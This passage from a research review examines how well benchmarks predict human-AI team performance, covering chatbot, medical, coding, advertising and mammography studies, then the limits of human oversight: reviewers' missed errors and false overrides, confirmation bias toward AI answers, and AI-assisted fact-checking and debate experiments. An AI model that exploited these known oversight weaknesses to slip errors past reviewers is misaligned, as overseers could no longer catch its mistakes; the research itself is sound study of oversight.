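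In most of these failures, people never received the right answer, so they can't have rejected it. In 69% of the GPT-4o cases and 58% of the Llama cases, the person's first real message did not closely restate the question. Often it was a related but ambiguous question, such as a math problem missing a crucial detail. Blocking copy and paste must have made this more common than it would be among people who have the text and can copy it.

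People also sometimes got a question right when the model alone had been right less than 10% of the time. In nearly half of those conversations, the model gave the right answer, so the person's wording may have helped it. In about 10% of them, it started with a wrong answer or none and reached the right one later. Some of the remaining successes must be luck, because a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

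These two effects help explain why the gap between the models shrank. GPT-4o had more accuracy to lose from incomplete questions, while Llama made more mistakes and people caught them more often. With GPT-4o, team accuracy was lower than the model's free-text accuracy on 57% of questions and higher on 15%. With Llama, it was lower on 39% and higher on 44%.

### Training a simulated user

If much of the loss comes from how people phrase their questions, a simulation of their phrasing might predict team scores without new participants. Chang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to play the user, with real conversations about 237 of the questions as examples. It learned to write an opening message, continue the conversation and eventually choose an answer. They then tested it on the other 159 questions, leaving out those with fewer than five real team answers:

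| Predictor of team accuracy | Correlation, GPT-4o | Average miss, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama | Average miss, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter-only score | .30 | 31 points | .21 | 40 points |
| Free-text score | .49 | 20 points | .61 | 20 points |
| IQA-EVAL, an earlier simulator | .50 | 18 points | .43 | 22 points |
| New simulator before training | .41 | 19 points | .39 | 23 points |
| New simulator after training | .63 | 15 points | .65 | 17 points |

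Training the simulator raised the correlation by .22 to .26. Before training, it made too few of the mistakes that people make and scored 100% on far more questions than real people did. Afterward, its results and the wording of its messages were closer to those of real people.

The improvement over free-text scoring, which needs no simulator, is smaller. The trained simulator's correlation was .14 higher than the free-text score's for GPT-4o but only .04 higher for Llama, which could easily be chance with 124 questions. A developer would most want to use the simulator to predict results with a new model, but the test does not show that it can do this, because its training conversations came from the same two models and the same five subjects.

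### Where medical advice was lost

ChatBench's participants had to choose among four answers. Most people who consult a chatbot have no such list, so the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues is closer to ordinary use. Each participant received up to two of ten medical scenarios, which three doctors had written and revised until they agreed on the best course of action. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The three AI groups and the control group each gave 600 responses.

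The models' separate results show how little their own scores revealed about those conversations:

| Model | Alone: named a relevant condition | In conversation: mentioned a relevant condition | Alone: chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

When tested alone, Command R+ was the worst of the three models at naming conditions. In conversations with people, it mentioned a relevant condition most often, but the differences between models were within the margin of error. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average, and GPT-4o scored 16 points higher than Llama 3. People using the models chose correctly less than 44.2% of the time, whichever model they had, and no group differed significantly from the control group.

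The control group's odds of naming conditions successfully were 1.76 times those of the AI groups, which implies that the control group succeeded a little under half the time. But the control group could search the web, so augmentation was negative only relative to people's usual tools. Participants might still have done better with a chatbot than with no tools. ChatBench's participants had no such tools when they worked alone, which probably helps explain why AI seemed to improve their performance so much.

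The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. In conversations with people, the chatbots mentioned one in 69% of cases, but people included one in their final answers in less than 35%. More than half of the drop came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition.

Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely, and in 16 of them the person's first message left out necessary information. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. Leaving out a single detail could change the advice. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told the one who added that the headache had come on suddenly to seek emergency care, and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

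People also had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. The scoring did not penalize wrong conditions, so people would have scored about 69% by listing every condition the chatbot mentioned. This may also have inflated the models' scores, since a model that lists many possibilities is more likely to include a relevant one.

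Bean and colleagues also tested how well MedQA, a standard benchmark based on medical licensing exams, would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. The models usually passed, but their accuracy was largely unrelated to how well people did with them on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while people who used it scored below 20%.

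The evidence for a gap between exam scores and people's performance with a model is convincing, but the evidence that the two are uncorrelated is weaker. Some scenarios had very few matching exam questions, including only six for tinnitus. A score of 80% on six questions has a standard error of about 16 points, and that much noise would hide a moderate correlation.

Simulated patients were not much better predictors. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%. Its success at naming conditions was unrelated to which scenarios real people found difficult. Its choice of action also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, it was either right all ten times or wrong all ten times. Like the untrained simulators in ChatBench, this one had only written instructions to follow.

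### Do stronger models help people more?

Both experiments suggest that a model's ability matters. In ChatBench, people did better with GPT-4o than with Llama in both conditions, and Riedl and Weidmann's estimates also favor GPT-4o. The benchmark ranked the two models correctly but overstated the difference between them.

Closely matched models may be harder to rank. The first ChatBench pilot, with 100 people, also included GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, and found no significant difference between it and GPT-4o. The researchers then dropped the smaller model to get more data on the others. But 100 people divided among three models are too few to rule out a difference of several points.

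Experiments with more models show that people do benefit from stronger ones. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks, either unaided or with one of 13 language models. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as more skilled ones.

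In a later paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) had more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers do tasks from their professions, again with one of 13 models or with none. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%, or two minutes of a 25-minute task. Having a model raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91 on a seven-point scale, but better models did not raise it further, even though the models' work without people improved steadily with computing power.

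Merali's explanation is that people stop once their work is good enough. The pay may have encouraged this. Participants received a fixed amount per task and a single bonus for a grade of 5 or higher, which gave them a reason to finish quickly but no reason to raise a 5 to a 7. Still, the average grade was below 5, so many participants could have earned more by improving their work. They may not have known how, or may not have noticed that it needed improving.

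A benchmark of quality could thus have predicted faster work in this experiment but not better work. Merali also relates people's results to the models' computing power and release dates. Newer models and those built with more computing power tend to score higher on benchmarks, but a model can also score well for other reasons, such as having seen the questions in training.

ChatBench and the medical experiment both used models from 2024. Newer models may cope better with incomplete questions, or they may improve mostly on exam questions they already answered well. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people will benefit or the gap will just grow.

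### Why two or three models are not enough

ChatBench's correlation of .45 and the weak correlation in the medical experiment mostly reflect differences between questions or scenarios. They show that a model's success on a particular question poorly predicts people's success on it. Someone choosing a model needs the correlation between models' benchmark scores and the average scores of the people who use them, which can be very different. A benchmark could mispredict people's success on many individual questions and still rank the models correctly, because the errors largely cancel when the scores are averaged over hundreds of questions.

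Comparing two models can't show how closely benchmark scores and team scores are correlated. Any two points lie on a straight line, so the correlation is always 1 or −1 unless the models tie on one of the scores. Three models are hardly better. Even if the two scores were unrelated, the correlation across three models would be stronger than .9, in one direction or the other, about 29% of the time.

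Merali's experiments used 13 models, which is a considerable improvement but still leaves a wide margin of error. An observed correlation of .6 with that many models would have a 95% confidence interval from .07 to .87. A researcher would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .5.

This would not be prohibitively expensive. ChatBench's main experiment had about 325 people per model. Testing 29 models with that many people each would take about 9,400 people. Paying them at ChatBench's rates would cost roughly $55,000, plus the recruitment platform's fees. Specialists such as doctors or engineers would cost far more.

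The choice of models would also affect the answer. A set ranging from tiny models to the best available would probably show a high correlation, since almost anyone does better with a very strong model than with a very weak one. Among the few leading models that a company might consider, the correlation could be much lower. The benchmark would also have to be difficult. Leading models' scores on MMLU, for example, are now too close together to predict much.

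A benchmark might predict team results better if it tested how a model behaves as a partner. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) scored 18 models on 240 tasks covering eight aspects of teamwork, and the best model got 82.2 out of 100. In most failures, the model identified the problem but did not act on it. General capability explained much of the score, but models with nearly the same capability differed by up to 11 points. Those differences might help people choose between similar models, or they might be specific to the test. The paper recommends checking whether the score improves predictions on different team tasks, beyond what general capability alone predicts, before anyone relies on it to choose models for a team.

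## Do team scores predict results in real work?

A team score is worth collecting only if it forecasts a later outcome better than a benchmark score does, or improves a forecast that already uses the benchmark. No study in this report makes that comparison. The AIQ studies came closest, because they predicted how well people would later do with a different AI. But participants all took the main test with ChatGPT, so its benchmark scores could not have explained differences between them. The evidence on *c* and its criterion tasks comes from groups without AI, and ChatBench tested how well benchmarks predict team scores, but not how well either predicts later outcomes.

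### The missing comparison

Suppose researchers take 40 models, each with a benchmark score *B*. They randomly assign people to work with each model on a set of test tasks, and the average result is that model's team score *T*. Three months later, employees of a large company answer customers' questions with the same versions of the models, again assigned at random. The outcome *O* is the share of customers who don't come back with the same problem. The employees should not be the people who did the test tasks, because a company choosing a model has to rely on scores from other people.

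The researchers then predict *O* twice, from *B* alone and from *B* and *T* together. With both predictors, the share of the variance in *O* that they explain is:

*R*² = (*b*² + *t*² − 2*bts*) / (1 − *s*²)

Here *b* is the correlation between the benchmark score and the outcome, *t* is the correlation between the team score and the outcome, and *s* is the correlation between the two scores. With the benchmark alone, the share is simply *b*². These are three invented results:

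| | *b* | *t* | *s* | *B* alone | *B* and *T* | Added by *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong team score | .50 | .60 | .60 | 25% | 39% | 14 points |
| Redundant team score | .50 | .40 | .80 | 25% | 25% | 0 points |
| Weak but distinct team score | .50 | .40 | .20 | 25% | 34% | 9 points |

The redundant score correlates .40 with the outcome, so it has predictive validity. It has no incremental validity, because the benchmark already contains everything useful in that score. The weak but distinct score predicts the outcome no better than the redundant score and worse than the benchmark, but it is still worth having because it measures something the benchmark doesn't.

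Showing that a team score adds something also takes far fewer models than showing that it is the better predictor. With the correlations in the top row, researchers would need about 37 models for an 80% chance of detecting the 14 extra points, but roughly 400 to show that .60 is really higher than .50. If the team score added only 5 points, detecting them would take about 110 models, which is more than most buyers would consider.

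In a study with a single model, the benchmark score would be the same for everyone, so any team score with some predictive value would beat it. The team score needs to predict results better than the human-alone score does.

Field studies answer a narrower question, which is whether a team's measured output corresponds to the result that someone actually wants.

### Product ideas and advertisements

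In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) gave 791 employees of the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble a day to write a product proposal addressing a real problem from their own business unit. They randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, and with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one research specialist and one commercial specialist. Experts who didn't know who had used AI rated the proposals from 1 to 10.

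| | Average quality, in standard deviations above a person alone without AI | Proposals in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Person without AI | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair without AI | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| Person with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% |

Augmentation was 0.37 standard deviations for people working alone but only about 0.15 for pairs, and the gain for pairs could be due to chance (*p* = .24). Nobody tested the AI alone, so synergy is unknown. Synergy may well have been low, since the AI wrote more than three-quarters of the sentences in many of the proposals.

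The choice of outcome changes the advice a company would take from this table. By average quality, adding a colleague to a person with AI gains almost nothing. But a company that develops only its best ideas cares more about the top 10%, where pairs with AI did about twice as well as individuals with AI. (That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, at *p* = .06.)

The experiment also shows how a gain at one stage can shrink at the next. Participants wrote five ideas, then chose one to develop. AI improved the ideas, but people who used it chose their best idea only about 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without AI and 20% for a random choice. The ideas they chose were still better on average because the whole set was better. Someone who scored only the five ideas would have missed that people with AI picked their best one less often.

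An expert's rating is a forecast of how a product would do. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, went further and showed their teams' work to the public. They paired 2,234 people either with another person or with an AI agent built on GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to make as many advertisements as it could for a think tank's annual report. The agent could write text, choose pictures and send messages, much as a human partner could.

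People paired with the agent each produced 50% more ads than people paired with another person. This doesn't show augmentation, because nobody worked alone for comparison. The gain also depends on counting ads per person. A human pair has two workers, so each pair with an agent produced about a quarter fewer ads than a human pair. The ads from pairs with an agent were also more alike, so the think tank got less choice than the count suggests.

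A separate group of people rated the ads on a seven-point scale. Ads from pairs that included the agent scored 0.32 points higher for text and 0.14 points lower for images than ads from pairs that didn't. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where users saw them 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times. Ads from the two kinds of pair did about equally well on clicks, cost per click and how long people spent reading the report.

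Each extra point in the text rating predicted about 3.5% more clicks per view and 5.5% more reading time. But the agent raised the text rating by only a third of a point, which implies about 1% more clicks, or one or two extra clicks per 100,000 views at the average click rate of 0.14%. The direct comparison could not have detected so small a gain, because its margin of error ran from about 6% fewer clicks to 4% more.

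The raters scored the ads in November 2024 and the campaign began in January 2025, so their ratings were a forecast. However, they rated the same ads that later ran. The ratings show that people can judge finished work with some accuracy, but they don't show that a test can predict how well a team will do on its next job.

Ju and Aral also found that in human pairs, people who sent a larger share of social and emotional messages produced more ads. In their regression estimates, sending only such messages, rather than none, was associated with 4.25 more ads per person. With an AI partner, it was associated with about half an ad fewer. These are only correlations, but they are further evidence that measures of good teamwork from human groups may not carry over to teams with an AI.

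### From code to software that people use

Software development leaves a record at every stage, so researchers can follow a gain further than they can with product ideas. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year. The company would measure productivity by counting merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes accepted into its software.

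The company reached its target in ten months. Average pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute only part of that rise to AI. They compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the output of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use the company had reached. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

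When managers make a number the target, people may find ways to raise it without doing more work. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't simply splitting one change into several, the easiest way to raise the count. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The researchers therefore think that developers did produce more code, though they point out that none of their checks measures how much that code accomplishes. By April 2026 the company was spending $856 a month per developer on one AI tool, Claude Code, or about $19 per pull request.

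The study's closest measure of a later outcome is the revert, a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one caused a problem. Reverts fell slightly as a share of pull requests, but their total number rose because there were so many more pull requests. The estimates imply that AI use raised reverts per developer by about 40%, compared with 80% for all pull requests.

A steady revert rate is reassuring but weak evidence of quality. Someone has to notice a fault before undoing it, and people were looking less closely, since the share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of a revert. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, more than any other kind of work, and the company's data could not show whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Developers were no more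 likely to follow their AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature, after allowing for how often they normally did each. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they can't rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

More accepted code is still not more software in use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the gain through the later stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. These are the estimated effects of adopting three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended:

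| Stage of production | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 times |

The same tools raised output by 180% or by 30%, depending on whether one counts commits or releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, and the result depends on how easily one can replace the other. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for the human work of reviewing and launching it.

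A simplified version of the model shows how strong the limit is. If *X* is the amount of code, *L* is human effort at the next stage, and the two have equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity), output is:

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*L*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. When *X* and *L* are both 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output to 1.21. Unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26.

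A release has no fixed size, so the 30% could understate the gain if developers now put more into each one. Demirer and colleagues therefore also counted apps and their users in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in some marketplaces and hardly at all in one. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies build for their own use, where the results could be better.

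Commits could still predict releases despite this. Suppose each developer's releases grew by exactly one-sixth as much as their commits, so that someone with 180% more commits had 30% more releases and someone with 60% more had 10% more. Growth in commits would then predict growth in releases perfectly, even though the two growth rates would be far apart. The averages show how much a gain shrinks between stages, but a test of incremental validity has to check whether the teams with the largest gains at one stage also have the largest gains at the next.

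### Cancers found and cancers missed

Breast screening offers a rare chance to check a team measure against an outcome that matters to patients. The team measure is the number of cancers that radiologists find with AI. The later outcome is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due (or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening). A program that finds more of the dangerous cancers should have fewer interval cancers.

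*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it.

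| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, which also reports that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. With AI, detection rose by 29% and interval cancers fell by 12%, with a 95% confidence interval for the latter from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial met its main aim of showing that interval cancers would not be more than 20% higher with AI, but it did not establish that AI reduces them.

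Given the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the rates imply that radiologists with AI found roughly 75 more cancers, but that only about 11 fewer women had an interval cancer (82 against 93). If all the extra cancers would otherwise have been diagnosed before the next screening, interval cancers would also have fallen by about 75, but even the most favorable end of the confidence interval is a fall of only about 33.

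Most of the extra cancers must therefore have been ones that would have been found later or never, unless the AI group happened to have more cancers to begin with. Finding a cancer early can save a woman's life even if it would not have caused symptoms for another three years, but finding one that would never have caused harm exposes her to unnecessary treatment. According to the position paper, a real benefit is more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues also counted fewer invasive interval cancers with AI (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), although they present these counts only as descriptive.

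The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (*p* = .031), but it is not an independent check on the detection rate. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

- with AI: 339 / (339 + 82) = 80.5%
- with AI, if interval cancers had stayed at the control group's rate: 339 / (339 + 93) = 78.5%

About 4.7 of the 6.7 points would have appeared even if AI had prevented no interval cancers. Interval cancers are a more direct measure of whether AI prevents missed cancers, but the trial was too small to give a clear answer about them.

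The trial compared only two ways of screening, so it can't show how well the team measure predicts the later outcome. To test that, researchers could check whether, among many radiologists or clinics that use the same AI, those with higher detection rates later have fewer interval cancers among the women they screened. They would need data on a very large number of women, since a clinic that screens 10,000 can expect only about 16 interval cancers.

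There is also some evidence on whether the AI's own score would have been a better guide. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the version used in the trial with a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. For the mammograms of women who later had an interval cancer, the figure hardly changed (44.5%, compared with 45.0%). The model had improved on the cancers that people were already finding, where a team has the least to gain. Some of the interval cancers may not have been visible on the earlier mammogram, in which case no version could have flagged them.

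## What do team measures show about human oversight of AI?

A person who oversees an AI is there to catch its mistakes, but when the AI is nearly always right, average accuracy depends mostly on cases where there was no mistake to catch. It therefore matters to report missed mistakes and false alarms separately, as doctors who evaluate breast screening do, because a single accuracy figure would hide the difference.

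### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose an AI decides 10,000 cases and gets 2% of them wrong. A reviewer checks every decision, catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overrides 2% of the correct decisions:

| | AI alone | AI with reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors that stand | 200 | 80 |
| Correct decisions wrongly overridden | 0 | 196 |
| Total errors | 200 (2%) | 276 (2.76%) |
| Expected loss per case | 2.0 | 0.82 |

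The reviewer lowers average accuracy to about 97%. Approving every decision without reading it would give 98%.

In the last row, a missed error counts as 100 times as bad as a wrong override. For example, a missed error might let through a dangerous dose of a drug, and a wrong override might briefly delay a safe dose while a pharmacist rechecks it. Under this assumption, the reviewer cuts the expected loss by more than half.

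The general formula needs five quantities besides the AI's error rate, *p*. The reviewer's detection rate is *d*, and the false-override rate is *f*. A missed error costs *M*, a wrong override costs *W*, and reviewing one case costs *R*:

- Loss without a reviewer = *pM*
- Loss with a reviewer = *p*(1 − *d*)*M* + (1 − *p*)*fW* + *R*

Subtracting one from the other shows that the reviewer is worth having if:

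*pdM* > (1 − *p*)*fW* + *R*

Average accuracy is the special case in which both kinds of error are equally harmful and review uses no resources. In the example, a missed error has to be only 1.63 times as harmful as a wrong override (0.0196 / 0.012) for the reviewer to break even, before counting the resources used for review. The formula also assumes that the reviewer corrects every error they catch. If some corrections fail, *d* should include only the successful ones.

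### What an oversight test has to report

A detection rate means little without the false-override rate, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewing tools. The best tool caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the results can't show whether the best tool was better at telling errors from correct work or just flagged more. Kulveit and colleagues propose 13 metrics for human-AI teams, but none is a false-override rate.

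Reviewers who become more suspicious usually detect more of the AI's errors but also override more of its correct answers. With the costs in the example, raising detection by one percentage point is worth accepting about two more points of false overrides. A reviewer who tried to maximize accuracy would be far too reluctant to intervene.

The severity of the errors a reviewer catches matters as much as the number. Suppose that 19 of every 20 errors each cause a loss of 10 and the other causes a loss of 1,810, so the average is still 100. A reviewer who catches 12 of the 20 has a detection rate of 60%, but prevents 6% of the loss if all 12 are minor and 96% if they include the severe one.

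A test should also report how long people had and what happened when they ran out of time. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), participants checked whether court cases met a list of legal requirements, some with an AI assistant and some without. They had up to ten minutes per case, though court staff typically spend about four. If time ran out, the software marked the unfinished requirements as satisfied, so a slow reviewer, like a careless one, would approve requirements without checking them. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes that evaluations of AI agents in companies report an arrangement's reliability together with its operating cost and the amount of human supervision it needs.

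Some reviewers can also stop a piece of work without correcting it. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), which tests AI-assisted social science, counts it as a success when the human supervisor withholds a flawed study from publication. This is sensible, because a safeguard can prevent a bad study without producing a good one. But an evaluation that counts these successes also has to report how many sound studies the supervisor stopped by mistake.

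Human oversight is hardest to test when AI errors are rare. If half the AI's outputs were wrong, 97% of the example reviewer's overrides would be justified. With an error rate of 2%, only 38% are, although the reviewer is equally skilled. Reviewers may stop objecting if their objections are usually mistaken, and they may start to skim after reading 49 correct outputs in a row. A test with many errors may therefore overestimate the share of errors that reviewers catch in real work.

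Testing at the real error rate takes many cases. At a 2% error rate, a reviewer has to check 2,500 outputs to encounter about 50 errors, and a detection rate of 60% measured on 50 errors has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Planting a few extra errors among real outputs would reduce the number of cases needed, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how closely the 100 planted errors resemble those in real papers.

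### Experiments with AI-assisted judges

Research on scalable oversight looks for ways for people to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are, usually with help from AI. The early results were mixed. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who consulted a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. In 2024, CriticGPT, a model that wrote critiques of AI output, did better than individual people, but people who used it did no better than the model alone. In early experiments, debate between AI models helped human judges mainly when the debaters could see a text that the judges could not.

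Four more recent papers report experiments with human judges. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation bias*, 2025) asked non-experts to check a model's answers by questioning it or searching the web. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) gave fact-checkers different amounts of an AI's written assessment. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, and Carro, Mester and colleagues (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026) tested it on little-known scientific and technical developments.

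| Task | Human-alone | AI-alone | Assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning a model about law, medicine and an invented language | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Checking a model's answers with web research | 73% (web research only) | 75% | 74% |
| The same, with research guidance from the model | 73% (web research only) | 75% | 73% |
| Fact-checking AI sentences, all cases | 75.1% | 87.7% | 91.3% |
| Fact-checking, only cases where the AI was unsure | 69.3% | 60.5% | 73.3% |
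| Debates about COVID-19 claims | 63.2% | 69.8% (AI judges, after a debate) | 70.1% |
| Debates about little-known developments | 41.3% | 85–93% | 57.6% |

Fact-checking is the only task where the assisted score is clearly higher than both the human-alone and AI-alone scores. In most of the experiments, the human-alone score is based on people's first answers, before they received any help.

### Questioning the model

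In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions. For each one, they gave a first answer, questioned a chatbot for as long as they liked and then answered again. The experimenters chose each person's questions so that the model had answered exactly three of the four correctly beforehand.

According to the published counts, people correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, which gives a rough detection rate of 38%. Their overall score of 71% implies that they were wrong on about 18% of the questions the model had got right. Because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, these new errors outnumbered the ones people caught.

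Even the 38% success rate overstates how well people checked the model. In 20 of the 72 successes, the chatbot gave the right answer this time and never clearly contradicted it. Recchia and colleagues credit useful questioning, such as getting the model to contradict itself, for only 40 of the successes, or about a fifth of the model's original mistakes.

Half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. They scored 73% overall, compared with 69% for the rest, and did better than the rest on questions the model had got wrong. However, the overall difference in improvement was not statistically significant, and the researchers had not planned the separate analysis of those questions.

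Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed the data behind the hopeful result from 2022. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy can make the team more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if the person can't judge the model's answers. But it works less well as models learn the remaining facts that people know.

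### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favor information that supports what one already believes. An overseer who sees the AI's answer first may therefore look for reasons it could be right instead of checking it for errors.

The second study by Recchia and colleagues gave people much better conditions for checking the AI's answers. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of web research per question. Participants saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning first and knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half of them also received a list of points to research, written by the same model.

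After doing their own research, participants were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gained confidence whenever they confirmed any of the model's claims. If an argument contains five true statements and one mistake that invalidates it, someone who checks only the true statements will feel reassured. In the study's second wave, participants still became more confident in wrong answers, even though they earned an extra $15 for each right answer.

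Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but the web may also contain misleading information on the questions that misled GPT-4, which could have led an unbiased researcher astray too. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer scored 73% as a group, about the same as everyone else. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, but ten people are too few to show that seeing those answers lowered the others' scores.

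The research guidance didn't help. In the first wave, people who received it did slightly worse than those who didn't (72% against 74%), and in the second the two groups didn't differ significantly. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to help a non-expert, so better guidance might have helped.

Hiding the AI's answer until people have formed their own view could reduce the bias, but Recchia and colleagues point out that this may not be enough. Someone asked to judge whether an AI is trustworthy can easily guess that it will claim to be. They may also assume that a system their employer has invested in must be good.

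### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues achieved synergy by dividing the work and limiting what the AI told people. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times for each sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed on the verdict.

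When that share was above 62%, the AI's verdict stood, and people judged the other 280 of the 1,918 sentences. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. Dividing the sentences this way raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Only showing the search results and quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, significantly improved on unaided judgment. On sentences the AI had judged correctly, this raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. On sentences the AI had judged wrongly, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

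Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict along with the evidence raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right but significantly lowered it when the AI was wrong, even though the software had warned them in several places that the AI's information could be misleading. There was no clear overall gain. Showing only the evidence and taking a majority vote brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

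The benefit of this help disappeared in a later round, when the participants were more practiced and unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing only the evidence no longer improved their judgments of the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full assessment, with its confidence, now made those judgments worse. An oversight test may therefore need repeating as reviewers gain experience, even if the AI stays the same.

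The 91.3% figure also overstates how well human oversight worked. The AI made about 236 errors on the full set, and about 125 of them were on sentences that no person saw because the AI was confident. Nobody had a chance to catch roughly three-quarters of the errors that remained in the best arrangement. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be somewhat smaller on new ones.

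### Debate with human judges

In debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Proponents hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose. Experimenters usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, which is correct half the time.

Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people as judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. Debates between two copies of GPT-4o, which could cite sources, raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate improved accuracy by about seven percentage points in both groups.

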